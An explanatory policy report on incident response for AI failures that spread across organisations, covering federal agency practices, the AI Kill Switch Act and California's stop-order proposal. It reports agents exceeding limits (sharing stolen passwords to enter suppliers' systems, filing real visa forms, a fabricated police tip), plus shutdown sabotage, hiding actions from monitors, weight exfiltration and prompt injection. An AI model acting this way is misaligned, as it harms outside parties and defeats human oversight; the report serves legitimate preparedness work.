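# Preparing AI developers and regulators for incidents that hit many systems or shared infrastructure

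## What a multi-system incident is and who responds to it

A multi-system incident is an event in which AI systems cause or spread harm across several separately run systems, or damage infrastructure that several organisations share. Shared infrastructure is any service that many organisations depend on, such as a region of a cloud platform, a widely used AI model, a payment network or the power grid. A shop's chatbot that quotes the wrong price to ten thousand customers does not qualify, because one company runs the chatbot and can switch it off. When harm spreads between organisations, nobody sees all of it, and often nobody has clear authority over all the systems involved.

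Governments and researchers took up the problem in earnest in 2025. In July, the US government's AI Action Plan called for planning to limit the effects of AI failures on critical services. Raunak and Cihon (2026) quoted the plan to a workshop of the US standards institute NIST in *AI Incident Management*. Also in July 2025, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warned in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that failures of advanced models could widely disrupt essential services and infrastructure networks. Their concern was loss of control, where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. A multi-system incident can begin with loss of control, but also with a bad software update.

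### Three routes from one system to many

In a common-cause failure, several systems fail together because one thing affects them all. Suppose a company updates its language model overnight, and the new version swaps the day and the month when it reads dates. By nine in the morning, a hospital has called patients in for the wrong appointments, a haulier has sent lorries to closed depots and a payroll bureau has paid several thousand people early. The three organisations exchange no data, but they all use the same model. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of AI in critical infrastructure from Australia's CSIRO, trace this exposure to the AI supply chain, which is everything needed to build and run a system, including data, model weights, software libraries, cloud providers and update channels. A compromise anywhere in that chain can put otherwise independent organisations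 at risk at the same time.

A cascade is a failure that spreads because one system's breakdown overloads or misleads the next. Suppose a bank's AI fraud filter starts declining valid cards. Shoppers try again, then pay through a rival network, whose own filter cannot keep up with the extra traffic and times out. Petrol stations that take only cards close their pumps. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, identifies electricity and information technology as the hubs from which such failures tend to escalate. Overload is the familiar mechanism, but misleading information matters as much where AI agents pass work to one another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this category "propagation and contagion", in which an error, a wrong belief or a malicious instruction travels along the links between agents.

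The third route is coordinated action by many agents. Suppose a software company sets four hundred agents to look for bugs in its own code, and the agents discover a notes file they can all edit. They use it to divide up the work and share passwords that one of them has found, and by evening they have logged in to the systems of eleven suppliers. This incident hit many systems because a group of agents was working in many places at once, not because one supplier's failure caused the next or a shared update broke them all. A group of agents also worked in many places at once in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

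Each route calls for different preparation. Planners want two things against a common cause: diversity, so that not everyone runs the same version of the same model, and rollback, the ability to return quickly to the last version that worked. Against a cascade they want isolation, which means cutting the link between systems before the failure spreads. Thapa and colleagues describe a permanent form of isolation called bounded deployment, in which the AI system has narrow permissions, few connections, a way to undo its changes and a human who must approve certain steps. Isolation would not have helped the hospital and the haulier, because there was no link between them to cut. With coordinated agents, responders need to find the source and stop it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at the NIST workshop pointed out that isolating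 a single machine may not contain an agent that can reach many tools and services. They asked for more attention to revoking credentials and to containment based on what an agent has permission to do.

Real incidents may well combine these routes. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical electricity transmission operator that uses a vendor's AI assistant to sort incidents and plan maintenance. An attacker corrupts one of the assistant's document sources. The assistant then recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks procedurally correct, and a tired employee accepts it under time pressure. The action strains neighbouring systems, while other tools reuse the same false information and slow the recovery. The operator would need to use rollback, isolation and a search for the source, probably fastest to slowest in that order, and would have to start before knowing which mattered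 most.

In the first hour, responders often see a dozen services go down and cannot yet tell why. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) covers far larger catastrophes, but one of its rules applies here too: an initial failure and its spread are separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A dozen simultaneous failures could equally come from a cascade or from one faulty update. The order in which the services failed and whether they share a supplier help responders distinguish the two. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that organisations that cannot grasp the scope of an AI incident may suspend far more of their systems than they need to.

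### Who can see what, and who can switch it off

Six kinds of actor take part in the response. Cloud and data-centre operators are infrastructure operators too, but the table lists them separately because AI models run on their machines. The table describes the usual arrangement, though contracts and national law change the details.

| Actor | What it can see | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|
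| Developer: trains the model and usually controls its main copies | Inputs, outputs and step-by-step records of the agents it hosts; which versions are in use | The hosted model, a bad version, one customer's access. Not copies that others have downloaded |
| Deployer: runs the model in its own product or operations | What the AI did inside its systems: logins, payments, changed files | The AI's credentials and connections; its own service |
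| Cloud or data-centre operator | Machines, accounts, volume and direction of traffic; seldom what a model is doing | Single machines, a customer's account, at worst a whole site |
| Infrastructure operator: runs a shared service such as a grid or an air traffic system | The state of its own network: load, faults, queues | Its own AI tools, and some users' connections to the network |
| Sector regulator | What the firms it supervises report, and what its inspectors find | Nothing directly. It can give orders to those firms where the law allows |
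| National emergency authority | Reports from several sectors, often late and second-hand | Usually nothing directly. It coordinates, and commands only where a statute says so |

The developer and the deployer each hold part of the record of an incident. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security firm Mitiga says that the vendor keeps the trace of a vendor-hosted agent's steps, while the customer keeps the logs of the systems the agent acted on. He advises companies to check an agent's account of its own actions against logs the agent cannot tamper with. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but his point about who holds the logs does not depend on it. He also counts roughly 30 cases that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party.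 The table does not include these outside parties, some of which had no contract with the developer and no reason to expect it to contact them.

The Carnegie Endowment (2022) found no widely accepted standard for dividing responsibility between customers and cloud providers in an incident; they settled it contract by contract. SecureWorld's *Who Owns the Cloud Incident at 2 AM?* suggests questions for customers to settle beforehand, including which employee may make requests of the provider and whether the provider has that person's authorisation on file. The article also reports that the US Government Accountability Office found federal agencies had not defined how they would coordinate response and recovery with their providers. Customers may therefore be unable to use a documented emergency control during an incident.

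Regulators are less directly involved. In the United States, each critical sector has a lead agency, called a Sector Risk Management Agency, which according to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) convenes owners and operators through standing channels for sharing information. That is a much weaker power than being able to give them orders. An emergency calls for decision authority, the recognised power to order an action without first seeking someone else's consent. A developer has this authority over its own servers and a grid operator has it over its own lines, but nobody clearly has it over both. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, similarly concludes that responsibility for AI agents in general is shared by developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and that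 none of them can make agents safe alone.

### When the AI system is the source

Most existing plans for computer emergencies assume that someone is attacking a system. US law accordingly defines a cybersecurity incident by what happens to the target: an event that endangers, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, or that breaks the law or security rules. In October 2026, the standards institute NIST, the signals intelligence agency NSA and the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA published ten voluntary practices that add a second category, the control incident, whose source is an AI system. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines it as an event in which AI agents take significant actions nobody instructed and breach the limits their operator set.

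The agencies write "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", because President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" in official communications. The White House published the order, which he signed on 29 September 2026, as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, so a US document about SI may concern ordinary software.

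The two kinds of incident overlap when an agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to, but each can also occur without the other. An agent that moves machinery without permission, or makes an unauthorised payment, causes a control incident without a cyberattack. Conversely, an attacker may hide a command in a web page that an agent reads, which is called prompt injection. NIST, NSA and CISA count whatever the agent then does as instructed, so they do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. The Mitiga executive calls this exclusion a blind spot. His criticism is fair from the victim's side, because a company cannot tell from its own logs whether somebody tricked the agent that entered its systems. The distinction is still useful to the developer, because an agent that overstepped its limits on its own needs a different repair from one that an outsider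 steered.

The update that swaps days and months fits neither definition well, because it involves no attacker and no agent oversteps a limit. NIST guidance may eventually cover such incidents. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the institute is considering guidance in two parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

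### The phases of emergency work

NIST, NSA and CISA divide incident response into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Older guidance for computer incidents had four phases. In the abstract of a talk that NIST (2026) hosted in May, Robert Saul, who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argued that each of these phases needs rethinking when the target is a model or an autonomous agent. The agencies wrote their five stages mainly for a single organisation that trains or tests agents. Every stage becomes harder when several organisations are involved.

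To prepare for an incident, an operator limits what each agent can reach, builds the means to block or terminate it, and runs drills. A common drill is the tabletop exercise, in which the people who would respond talk through a scenario and make the decisions it would require. Saul (2026) advises teams to draw up a decision tree in advance that shows what they can isolate without breaking production, and the consequences of doing nothing. For a shared service, the tree has to account for other people's production systems too.

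To detect incidents, operators watch the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network, and keep the logs where agents cannot alter them. The National Law Review, in its summary of the practices, also mentions "canaries", which operators deploy to catch agents that have escaped their intended boundaries. A plan also needs triggers, which are observable conditions, fixed in advance, that start an emergency procedure, so that staff don't have to debate during an incident whether it is serious enough. When an incident spans several organisations, each may see only a small anomaly, below its own trigger.

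To respond to an incident, the practices call for shutting down the affected runs automatically, pausing similar agents, and revoking any credentials the agents obtained. Participants in the NIST workshop warned that attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, which is why automation matters. Responders must also preserve evidence, including model weights, intermediate versions and logs, which a hasty clean-up can destroy.

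*Recover.* Before restarting, the operator rebuilds from versions it has verified and checks that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying the agent's recorded steps. If the incident happened during training, a careless recovery can reinforce the behaviour that caused it or make that behaviour harder to detect next time. When several organisations are involved, the order of restarts also matters, because a service that restarts before one it relies on may fail again.

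The *report* stage is listed last but runs through the whole incident. The operator notifies everyone whose systems the agents compromised, including those whose systems were used only to reach others, and meets its legal duties to government. NIST's workshop slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguish reporting, which is formal notification to a designated authority, from information sharing, which is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments.

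### Where the views part

Few people dispute the phases, but there is disagreement about where to put the effort. Some want developers to act first, within existing cyber and emergency plans. Others want a public authority that can issue a stop order, a binding government instruction to slow, disconnect or shut down an AI system. A third group favours spending on reducing shared dependence before a crisis.

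This reflects a dispute about who decides. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) examines two agent incidents from that year. It finds that the responsible organisations, as well as the agents, failed to coordinate, and it argues for a designated coordinating authority. However, a coordinator does not need the power to give orders, and the developer is usually best placed to shut a system down.

They also differ over what can be foreseen. If planners can estimate which systems would fail together, they can pay to diversify those systems. But *Resilience Meets Autonomy* argues that cascades often exceed what any system can represent, and that better technology will not eliminate surprises. If that is right, money is better spent on containment and recovery.

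*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* draws on nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and cybersecurity for commitments to notify, shared procedures and standing forums. These measures may not transfer directly to AI, because a nuclear plant is an enclosed site with an operator the regulator knows, while a single AI model may be running inside a thousand companies at once.

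## The case for developers acting first within existing cyber and emergency plans

People who want developers to act first argue that in the minutes after something goes wrong, a developer that hosts a model can already check its records and shut the model down without anyone's consent. When the update swapped days and months, the hospital, the haulier and the payroll bureau each saw only its own fault. The developer could have compared the three complaints and restored the old version for everyone at once. A regulator would have had to discover that the faults had one cause, find the company that could fix it, and tell that company to do what it would probably have done anyway.

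Computer incident responders also have working procedures. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces NIST's guidance on computer incidents back to 1991. NIST first published its current guide, Special Publication 800-61, in 2004 and finalised the third revision in April 2025 (NIST, 2025). The guide is written for incident response teams in any organisation, so a hospital, a cloud provider and an AI developer can all work from the same outline. In January 2025, CISA added a 33-page playbook for the voluntary sharing of information about AI security incidents. About 150 specialists from government and industry contributed to it, according to *CISA Guidebook Enables Cybersecurity Collaboration in AI Community* (Smith, 2025). The playbook's checklist covers what happened, how the organisation detected it, and which AI systems and users it affected.

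A separate emergency system for AI would also slow the response. If attacks, stray agents and faulty updates were each handled by a different office, someone would have to determine the cause before anyone could help. Matthews's *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* describes a run of disruptions in November 2026 that included a daylong Microsoft outage, a nationwide halt to flights and trouble at banks. A former deputy head of the FBI's cyber division called one week of it a mixture of attacks and outages, while officials said they had no evidence that the wider series was coordinated or malicious. When causes are this unclear, a single point of contact for every kind of failure saves time.

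US policy has so far taken this approach. The AI Action Plan, as Raunak and Cihon quote it, calls for the government to build AI incident response into existing doctrine, for both public bodies and private companies.

### The ten practices, stage by stage

NIST, NSA and CISA published the fullest version of this approach, a set of ten voluntary practices, on 16 October 2026. The agencies based the practices on the third revision of SP 800-61 and expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details. The incident in which a software company's four hundred bug-hunting agents logged in to eleven suppliers helps show what each practice would have changed.

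*Prepare.* Practice 1 covers technical controls on what an agent can reach. Where possible, the agent should work on infrastructure that the developer uses once and discards. It should connect to the network only through a monitored gateway that allows connections to approved addresses. The four hundred agents would then have needed a flaw in the gateway to reach any supplier that was not on the list. According to the National Law Review, the agencies tell developers to assume, when designing controls, that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. They single out any channel through which an agent could copy the model's weights or run a model unmonitored, presumably because a copy elsewhere would survive a shutdown. Before relying on their controls, developers should also have both people and AI systems attack them. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI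 incident practices* quotes a caution that developers should use AI testers only where a tester that strays could not harm critical systems.

Under Practice 2, which concerns the organisation, the developer sets up a way to score severity, opens a channel for outsiders to report problems, and brings in independent auditors. It also assesses the risk before each training run, evaluation or deployment, and starts only if senior leadership is satisfied with the result. One assessment can cover several runs, so an executive may approve a programme of experiments without reviewing each one.

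*Detect.* Under Practice 3, the developer writes down what each agent may do, so that its monitors can check the agent's behaviour against it. This matters because an agent can use a permitted login for a forbidden purpose. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes a research agent that may inspect code but may not contact the project's real maintainer. If the agent did contact the maintainer, a conventional security log would show only a valid account using the access it was given.

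Under Practice 4, the developer should try to defeat the monitors. It should also treat whatever a monitored agent writes as a possible attack on the monitor, because many monitors are AI models that read the agent's text and may be misled by it.

*Respond.* Under Practice 5, the developer should preserve evidence, including the actions and tool calls that its controls rejected, because a refused attempt can show what an agent was trying to do. The logs should be time-stamped and complete enough to reconstruct what each agent did. People should verify the key facts, and any model that helps them should come from a different family than the model under investigation, since a model from the same family might share its faults.

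Under Practice 6, the agencies want shutdown policies for unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that break down or show signs of tampering. A run may therefore have to stop because nobody can monitor it, even if its agents have done nothing wrong. After a shutdown, the developer checks similar agents for the same failure, rebuilds the compromised environments, and removes any hidden channels or code that would let an agent back in. In the example, if the developer stopped the four hundred agents but left their shared notes file in place, the next batch would get the stolen passwords.

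The *Recover* stage has one practice, the seventh, which is the strictest of the ten. Before restarting any agent, the developer checks that the monitors, logging, network restrictions and shutdown mechanism work. It patches whatever weakness the agent exploited, or reports it to someone who can. It also records the decision to restart and the risk it accepts, and writes an account of the incident. The requirement that senior leadership be satisfied applies to resuming as well as to starting.

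*Report.* Under Practice 8, the developer notifies affected parties and gives their responders timelines and transcripts. Under Practice 9, after making the reports the law requires, the developer volunteers details of control incidents and near misses to the AI centres at NIST and NSA. A near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. These voluntary reports should explain what the agents did without permission and why, because another developer could not learn what to look for from a list of compromised machines. Under Practice 10, the developer informs the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

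No law requires developers to follow the ten practices. In the National Law Review article, a lawyer who belongs to a NIST consortium task force predicts that the practices will become the benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. If these predictions are right, a developer that ignored the practices would face legal risk even without a new regulator. However, a court would judge the developer's conduct only after the harm had occurred.

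### Who may stop a run, and who may restart it

Under the practices, software may stop an agent automatically, but restarting it requires approval from the company's top leaders. This is sensible for a training run, because a needless stop wastes some computing time, while a needless restart may repeat the harm. But when a thousand companies are using the model, shutting it down without warning could itself cause a multi-system incident, which makes the decision to stop it much harder.

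Developers largely set their own rules for that choice, and can change them. After OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, it said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

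A written plan does not guarantee that somebody has the authority to use it. TechTarget's *The incident response mistake 73% of leaders make* describes a 2026 survey of 600 senior security decision-makers by Sygnia. Ninety-nine per cent of the organisations had a formal plan, yet 73 per cent of the respondents said that they would not be fully ready to carry it out if a major attack came the next day. They most lacked decision authority fixed in advance and rehearsed routes for escalating decisions. Sygnia sells incident response, so it benefits from such worries, and the survey covered cyberattacks on ordinary companies, not AI laboratories. Still, a developer-first plan would be most vulnerable to this weakness, because it depends on one company deciding quickly.

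The White House Accord on Super Intelligence adds a little outside scrutiny. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. An auditor or a board committee could ask whether the people who approved a restart had good grounds. But the accord has no legal force, so nobody outside a company can use it to compel the company to stop.

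### What the existing guidance lacks

NIST's own Internal Report 8621 collects the objections to relying on current procedures. It summarises the May 2026 workshop, which drew more than 400 participants, and warns that the usual incident response life cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. Japan AISI takes the similar view that SP 800-61 and similar guidance do not adequately cover systems whose reasons for acting nobody can observe, or whose abnormal behaviour nobody can control.

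Some of the gaps are technical. Executive Gov reports that security teams watch networks, devices and logins, so they may miss a hidden instruction in a document, a change in how a model behaves or an agent that exceeds its permissions. Workshop participants also wanted records of the agent's reasoning steps. Because an AI system can give different outputs under similar conditions, investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure, which makes the original records more valuable than in an ordinary software fault. Those records may also contain customers' private information. MeriTalk notes that participants saw a tension between keeping prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting their contents.

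Other gaps lie between companies, and these matter more when an incident involves several of them. Model providers, resellers, cloud companies and managed service firms may each control some of the records or tools needed for repairs. If a customer bought its AI through a reseller, neither may have the right to demand the logs. Participants therefore asked for contracts that require companies to give notice of incidents, allow audits and keep evidence. They also wanted tabletop exercises involving AI agent failures and a common format for incident reports.

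NIST plans to revise SP 800-61 in response and is considering two parts. Part A, on cybersecurity incidents, is the more certain of the two. Part B would cover misuse and malfunction, to address the concern that a perfectly secure system can still produce wrong outputs or unsafe decisions. NIST may also revise its guides on managing logs and sharing threat information, and it plans a standing community where responders can compare lessons. The road map sets no deadlines.

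The order of this work leaves a gap in the case for developers acting first. Ten practices now cover runaway agents in training or evaluation, and Part A would cover attacks on AI systems. The update that swaps days and months and the fraud filter that overloads a neighbouring system would both fall under Part B, which NIST may or may not write. Yet the developer's advantages are clearest in these cases, since a rollback needs no police investigation or foreign intelligence. Defenders of existing plans can fairly answer that the missing guidance should simply be written. Almost everything the workshop asked for, from contract terms to better logs, fits within procedures that response teams already use.

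### Federal roles in a major incident

When an incident is too large for the companies involved, the US government uses the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, published in 2016. CISA released a draft update in December 2024 and took public comments until 14 February 2025. Matthews still described the update as a draft in November 2026, so the 2016 plan appears to remain in force.

Under the draft, the federal response would be coordinated by a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, through which agencies combine their existing powers. The FBI would lead efforts to investigate and counter the threat. CISA would give affected organisations technical help, and intelligence officials would gather and analyse information about whoever or whatever was behind the incident.

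This division suits an attack by a hostile group better than it suits the case of the four hundred agents. In that case, CISA would be helping eleven suppliers clean their systems while the FBI looked for the source, which would be a software company. The company would be under investigation while the response depended on its engineers, who could best explain what the agents had done. Its lawyers might well advise the engineers to say less just when the suppliers' responders needed transcripts. Federal agencies could settle in advance how a developer takes part in the coordination group and what protection its disclosures receive, without creating a new emergency body.

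The White House nonetheless has a new body, the Super Intelligence Force. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 this task force declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, the day before the ten practices appeared, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for laboratories to report incidents to federal officials. Depending on his design, a developer in the middle of an emergency might be required to report to CISA, choose to report to the centres at NIST and NSA, and also report to the task force. People who favour existing plans fear this duplication, and a single federal intake point would remove most of it.

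### Organisations that the agents harm

NIST, NSA and CISA address their practices mainly to organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little human supervision, and add that deployers may use them too. The victims of incidents usually belong to none of these groups. In TechRadar, the Mitiga executive names Hugging Face (in the July attack), Australia's Medicare portal and the US State Department's online forms among the outside parties that AI agents reached in 2026. None of the organisations on his list was training or evaluating an agent at the time.

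He finds the same slant in the details. Practice 3 lists four layers to monitor but leaves out identity, meaning the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts on another party's system. (The agencies do refer developers to a separate federal report on protecting identity tokens, as Executive Gov points out, but that is security advice, not a fifth layer of monitoring.) Under Practice 6, a developer revokes only the credentials it controls, so the victim must find and cancel the rest. The victim may also learn of a breach after the evidence is gone, because many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. By his account, OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies.

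The best reply is that victims already have a guide. SP 800-61 is for every organisation's response team, and to the victim an agent that breaks in is an intruder like any other. The Mitiga executive agrees at least on this point, and tells victims to treat the event as an intrusion and report it to CISA, the police and their sector's own channels. Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) gives companies similar legal advice. It recommends updating existing response plans, trimming unnecessary access, preserving AI-related evidence and testing containment, none of which requires a separate AI emergency procedure. The victim cannot produce its own account of what the agent was doing and why, but Practice 8 asks the developer to supply one. On this reading, the two sets of guidance complement each other, provided that developers send the notice promptly.

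The reply works well for break-ins but poorly for conduct that looks like ordinary use. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model under test that was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems, so its security team had no intrusion to respond to. The Mitiga executive mentions another Anthropic model, which sent the Philadelphia police a fabricated tip that went undetected for 72 days. Neither case would have triggered an existing cyber plan, and the recipients could hardly have known an AI agent was involved until the developer told them.

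Both the objection and the reply assume that there is a developer who can report the incident. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available AI models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it moved between devices. The company that released such a model has no log of the worm's steps, no list of the machines it has entered and no hosted copy to switch off. The infected organisations and their cyber responders would have to contain the worm without the company's help, using their existing procedures. Matias and Zhang conclude that incident reporting has to extend beyond frontier developers to openly available models and agent tools that nobody supervises centrally.

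## The case for a public authority that can order a stop

Supporters of a public stop order argue first that a company doesn't bear all the harm its agents cause. When the four hundred agents entered the systems of eleven suppliers, the software company that had deployed them lost some computing time and reputation. The suppliers had to change passwords, search their records and explain themselves to their customers. If the company considers only its own losses when deciding whether to stop its agents, it will stop them later than the suppliers would want. Courts can make the company pay for some of the suppliers' losses afterward. CalMatters reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents.

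Even a well-meaning company may hesitate to shut down a popular model, because doing so loses revenue, breaks promises to customers and can look like an admission of fault. Its managers may wait another hour for more evidence. An official who can order a stop doesn't have those commercial worries, though they may fear being blamed for an unnecessary shutdown. An order can also help managers who already want to stop, because they can tell customers and shareholders that the law left them no choice.

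A developer also has no authority over the other firms involved. The company that makes the bank's fraud filter can switch the filter off, but it cannot tell a rival card network to limit repeat payments, or a cloud provider to suspend an account that stray agents opened. A public authority with wide enough powers could give all of them compatible instructions. This is probably the best argument for public authority in a multi-system incident, because it holds even if every company is honest and acts quickly. But the main US federal proposal does much more about reluctant developers than about the other firms.

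### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. The bill would require certain companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their AI systems and let the secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it.

The bill applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others, for example as a hosted service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The secretary, acting through the director of CISA, would revise the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so these thresholds could change.

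These tests pick out large commercial models, which makes sense if the worry is a very capable system that escapes control, but they are a poor guide to which systems could start a cascade. The bill would not cover the bank's fraud filter, which might cost a few million dollars to train, even if it brought down a payment network. A grid operator that used a large model only in its own control room would also fall outside the bill, because it would not offer the model to anyone else. The secretary could send an order to the model's developer, but not to the grid operator.

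Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference (running a trained model to answer requests), cut off users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the system down. The secretary would also have to consider requiring graduated measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. The hospital, the haulier and the payroll bureau needed that last measure, a rollback.

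The secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. Four kinds of event qualify:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
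- the system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own model weights without permission.

The threshold is therefore high for some incidents and low for others. If the update that swaps days and months caused $40 million of damage, the secretary could not act under the second category, even if the damage was growing every hour. But an agent that hid a single trivial action from its monitor would meet the third category, which requires no harm. In that case, the secretary would have to rely on the requirement that any order be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

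The emergency power also requires that an incident has "occurred", whereas the graduated measures are meant to apply when there is evidence of a credible risk. A company could therefore have to build the means to act early while the government had to wait for an incident.

Under the bill, the company would carry out the order itself, and Homeland Security would have no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The company would have to act as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify compliance by audit, on-site inspection or other forensic review.

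Ordinary violations would carry a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. At the higher rate, a company that barely met the revenue test would owe a year's revenue from the system in 25 days. A much larger company could afford to hold out longer, though the secretary could also ask the attorney general to take it to court. The department would have to give notice and the opportunity for a hearing before imposing either penalty, so the fines would work mainly as a threat.

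*Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported on 26 November that Lieu's bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If it doesn't, he will be better placed to try again in January, when he becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus and his party takes control of the House.

### An attack that starts inside a test

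Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face, but the bill probably would not have covered that attack. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system under controlled conditions to find its faults. OpenAI said the attack happened during an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced exploitation.

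The exclusion makes sense because safety researchers regularly set up situations in which a model might resist shutdown or deceive its monitor, to see whether it will. Without the exclusion, the company would have to report each test in which the model did so as a covered incident, and companies might run fewer tests.

Lawyers for the government could still argue that the exclusion does not apply outside the test environment. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an agent that has reached another company's production servers is no longer in one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company could reply that the agents were still working on the task they were given in the test. A narrower exclusion, limited to conduct inside the test environment, would still protect the researchers but would not cover agents that escape.

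A second difficulty would remain because the bill covers systems that a company offers to third parties, but the attack involved a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast. An unreleased model has no customers and no revenue from the previous year. The gap is serious because developers may give their newest models unusual freedom in training and evaluation. CISA could perhaps narrow the gap when it revises the definitions, but Congress could close it more reliably by covering models in development.

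### California's proposal

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly, according to CBS News in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). He returned to the idea in September 2026 with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites agents that had worked, sometimes collectively, to defeat AI companies' security protocols. The order gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law, but CBS News notes that it did not itself require a kill switch.

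Newsom released the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November with an announcement titled *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The report's expert panel included Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who studies the governance of technology.

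The report gives the developer the first duty to contain a failure. The state could step in when a system poses an imminent danger and the developer cannot or will not contain it, according to Saxena in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, in *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, gives threats to life and major cyberattacks as examples of such danger. A stop order would remain in force while the company appealed, and a complete shutdown would be the last resort.

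California's approach differs from the federal bill in when the government may act. Under H.R. 9917, the secretary would have to wait for an incident but could then issue an order at once, even to a company that was already responding well. California could act before the harm occurred, but only after the developer had failed or refused to contain the danger. This condition gives the developer the first chance to respond, since it knows its own model better, but it doesn't settle what happens when a developer cooperates and is too slow. Legislators would do well to decide beforehand how long an attempt at containment may last before it counts as a failure, perhaps with a different time limit for each kind of danger.

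The California proposal also goes further in preparing for an order. Al Bayan reports that developers would draw up containment procedures with their cloud providers for halting training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access. Because these procedures include training, the state's orders might cover the unreleased models that H.R. 9917 seems to miss. Involving cloud providers also partly answers the complaint that a developer cannot command other firms, although the hospital, the bank and the grid operator would still need their own plans. But according to the report, models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable.

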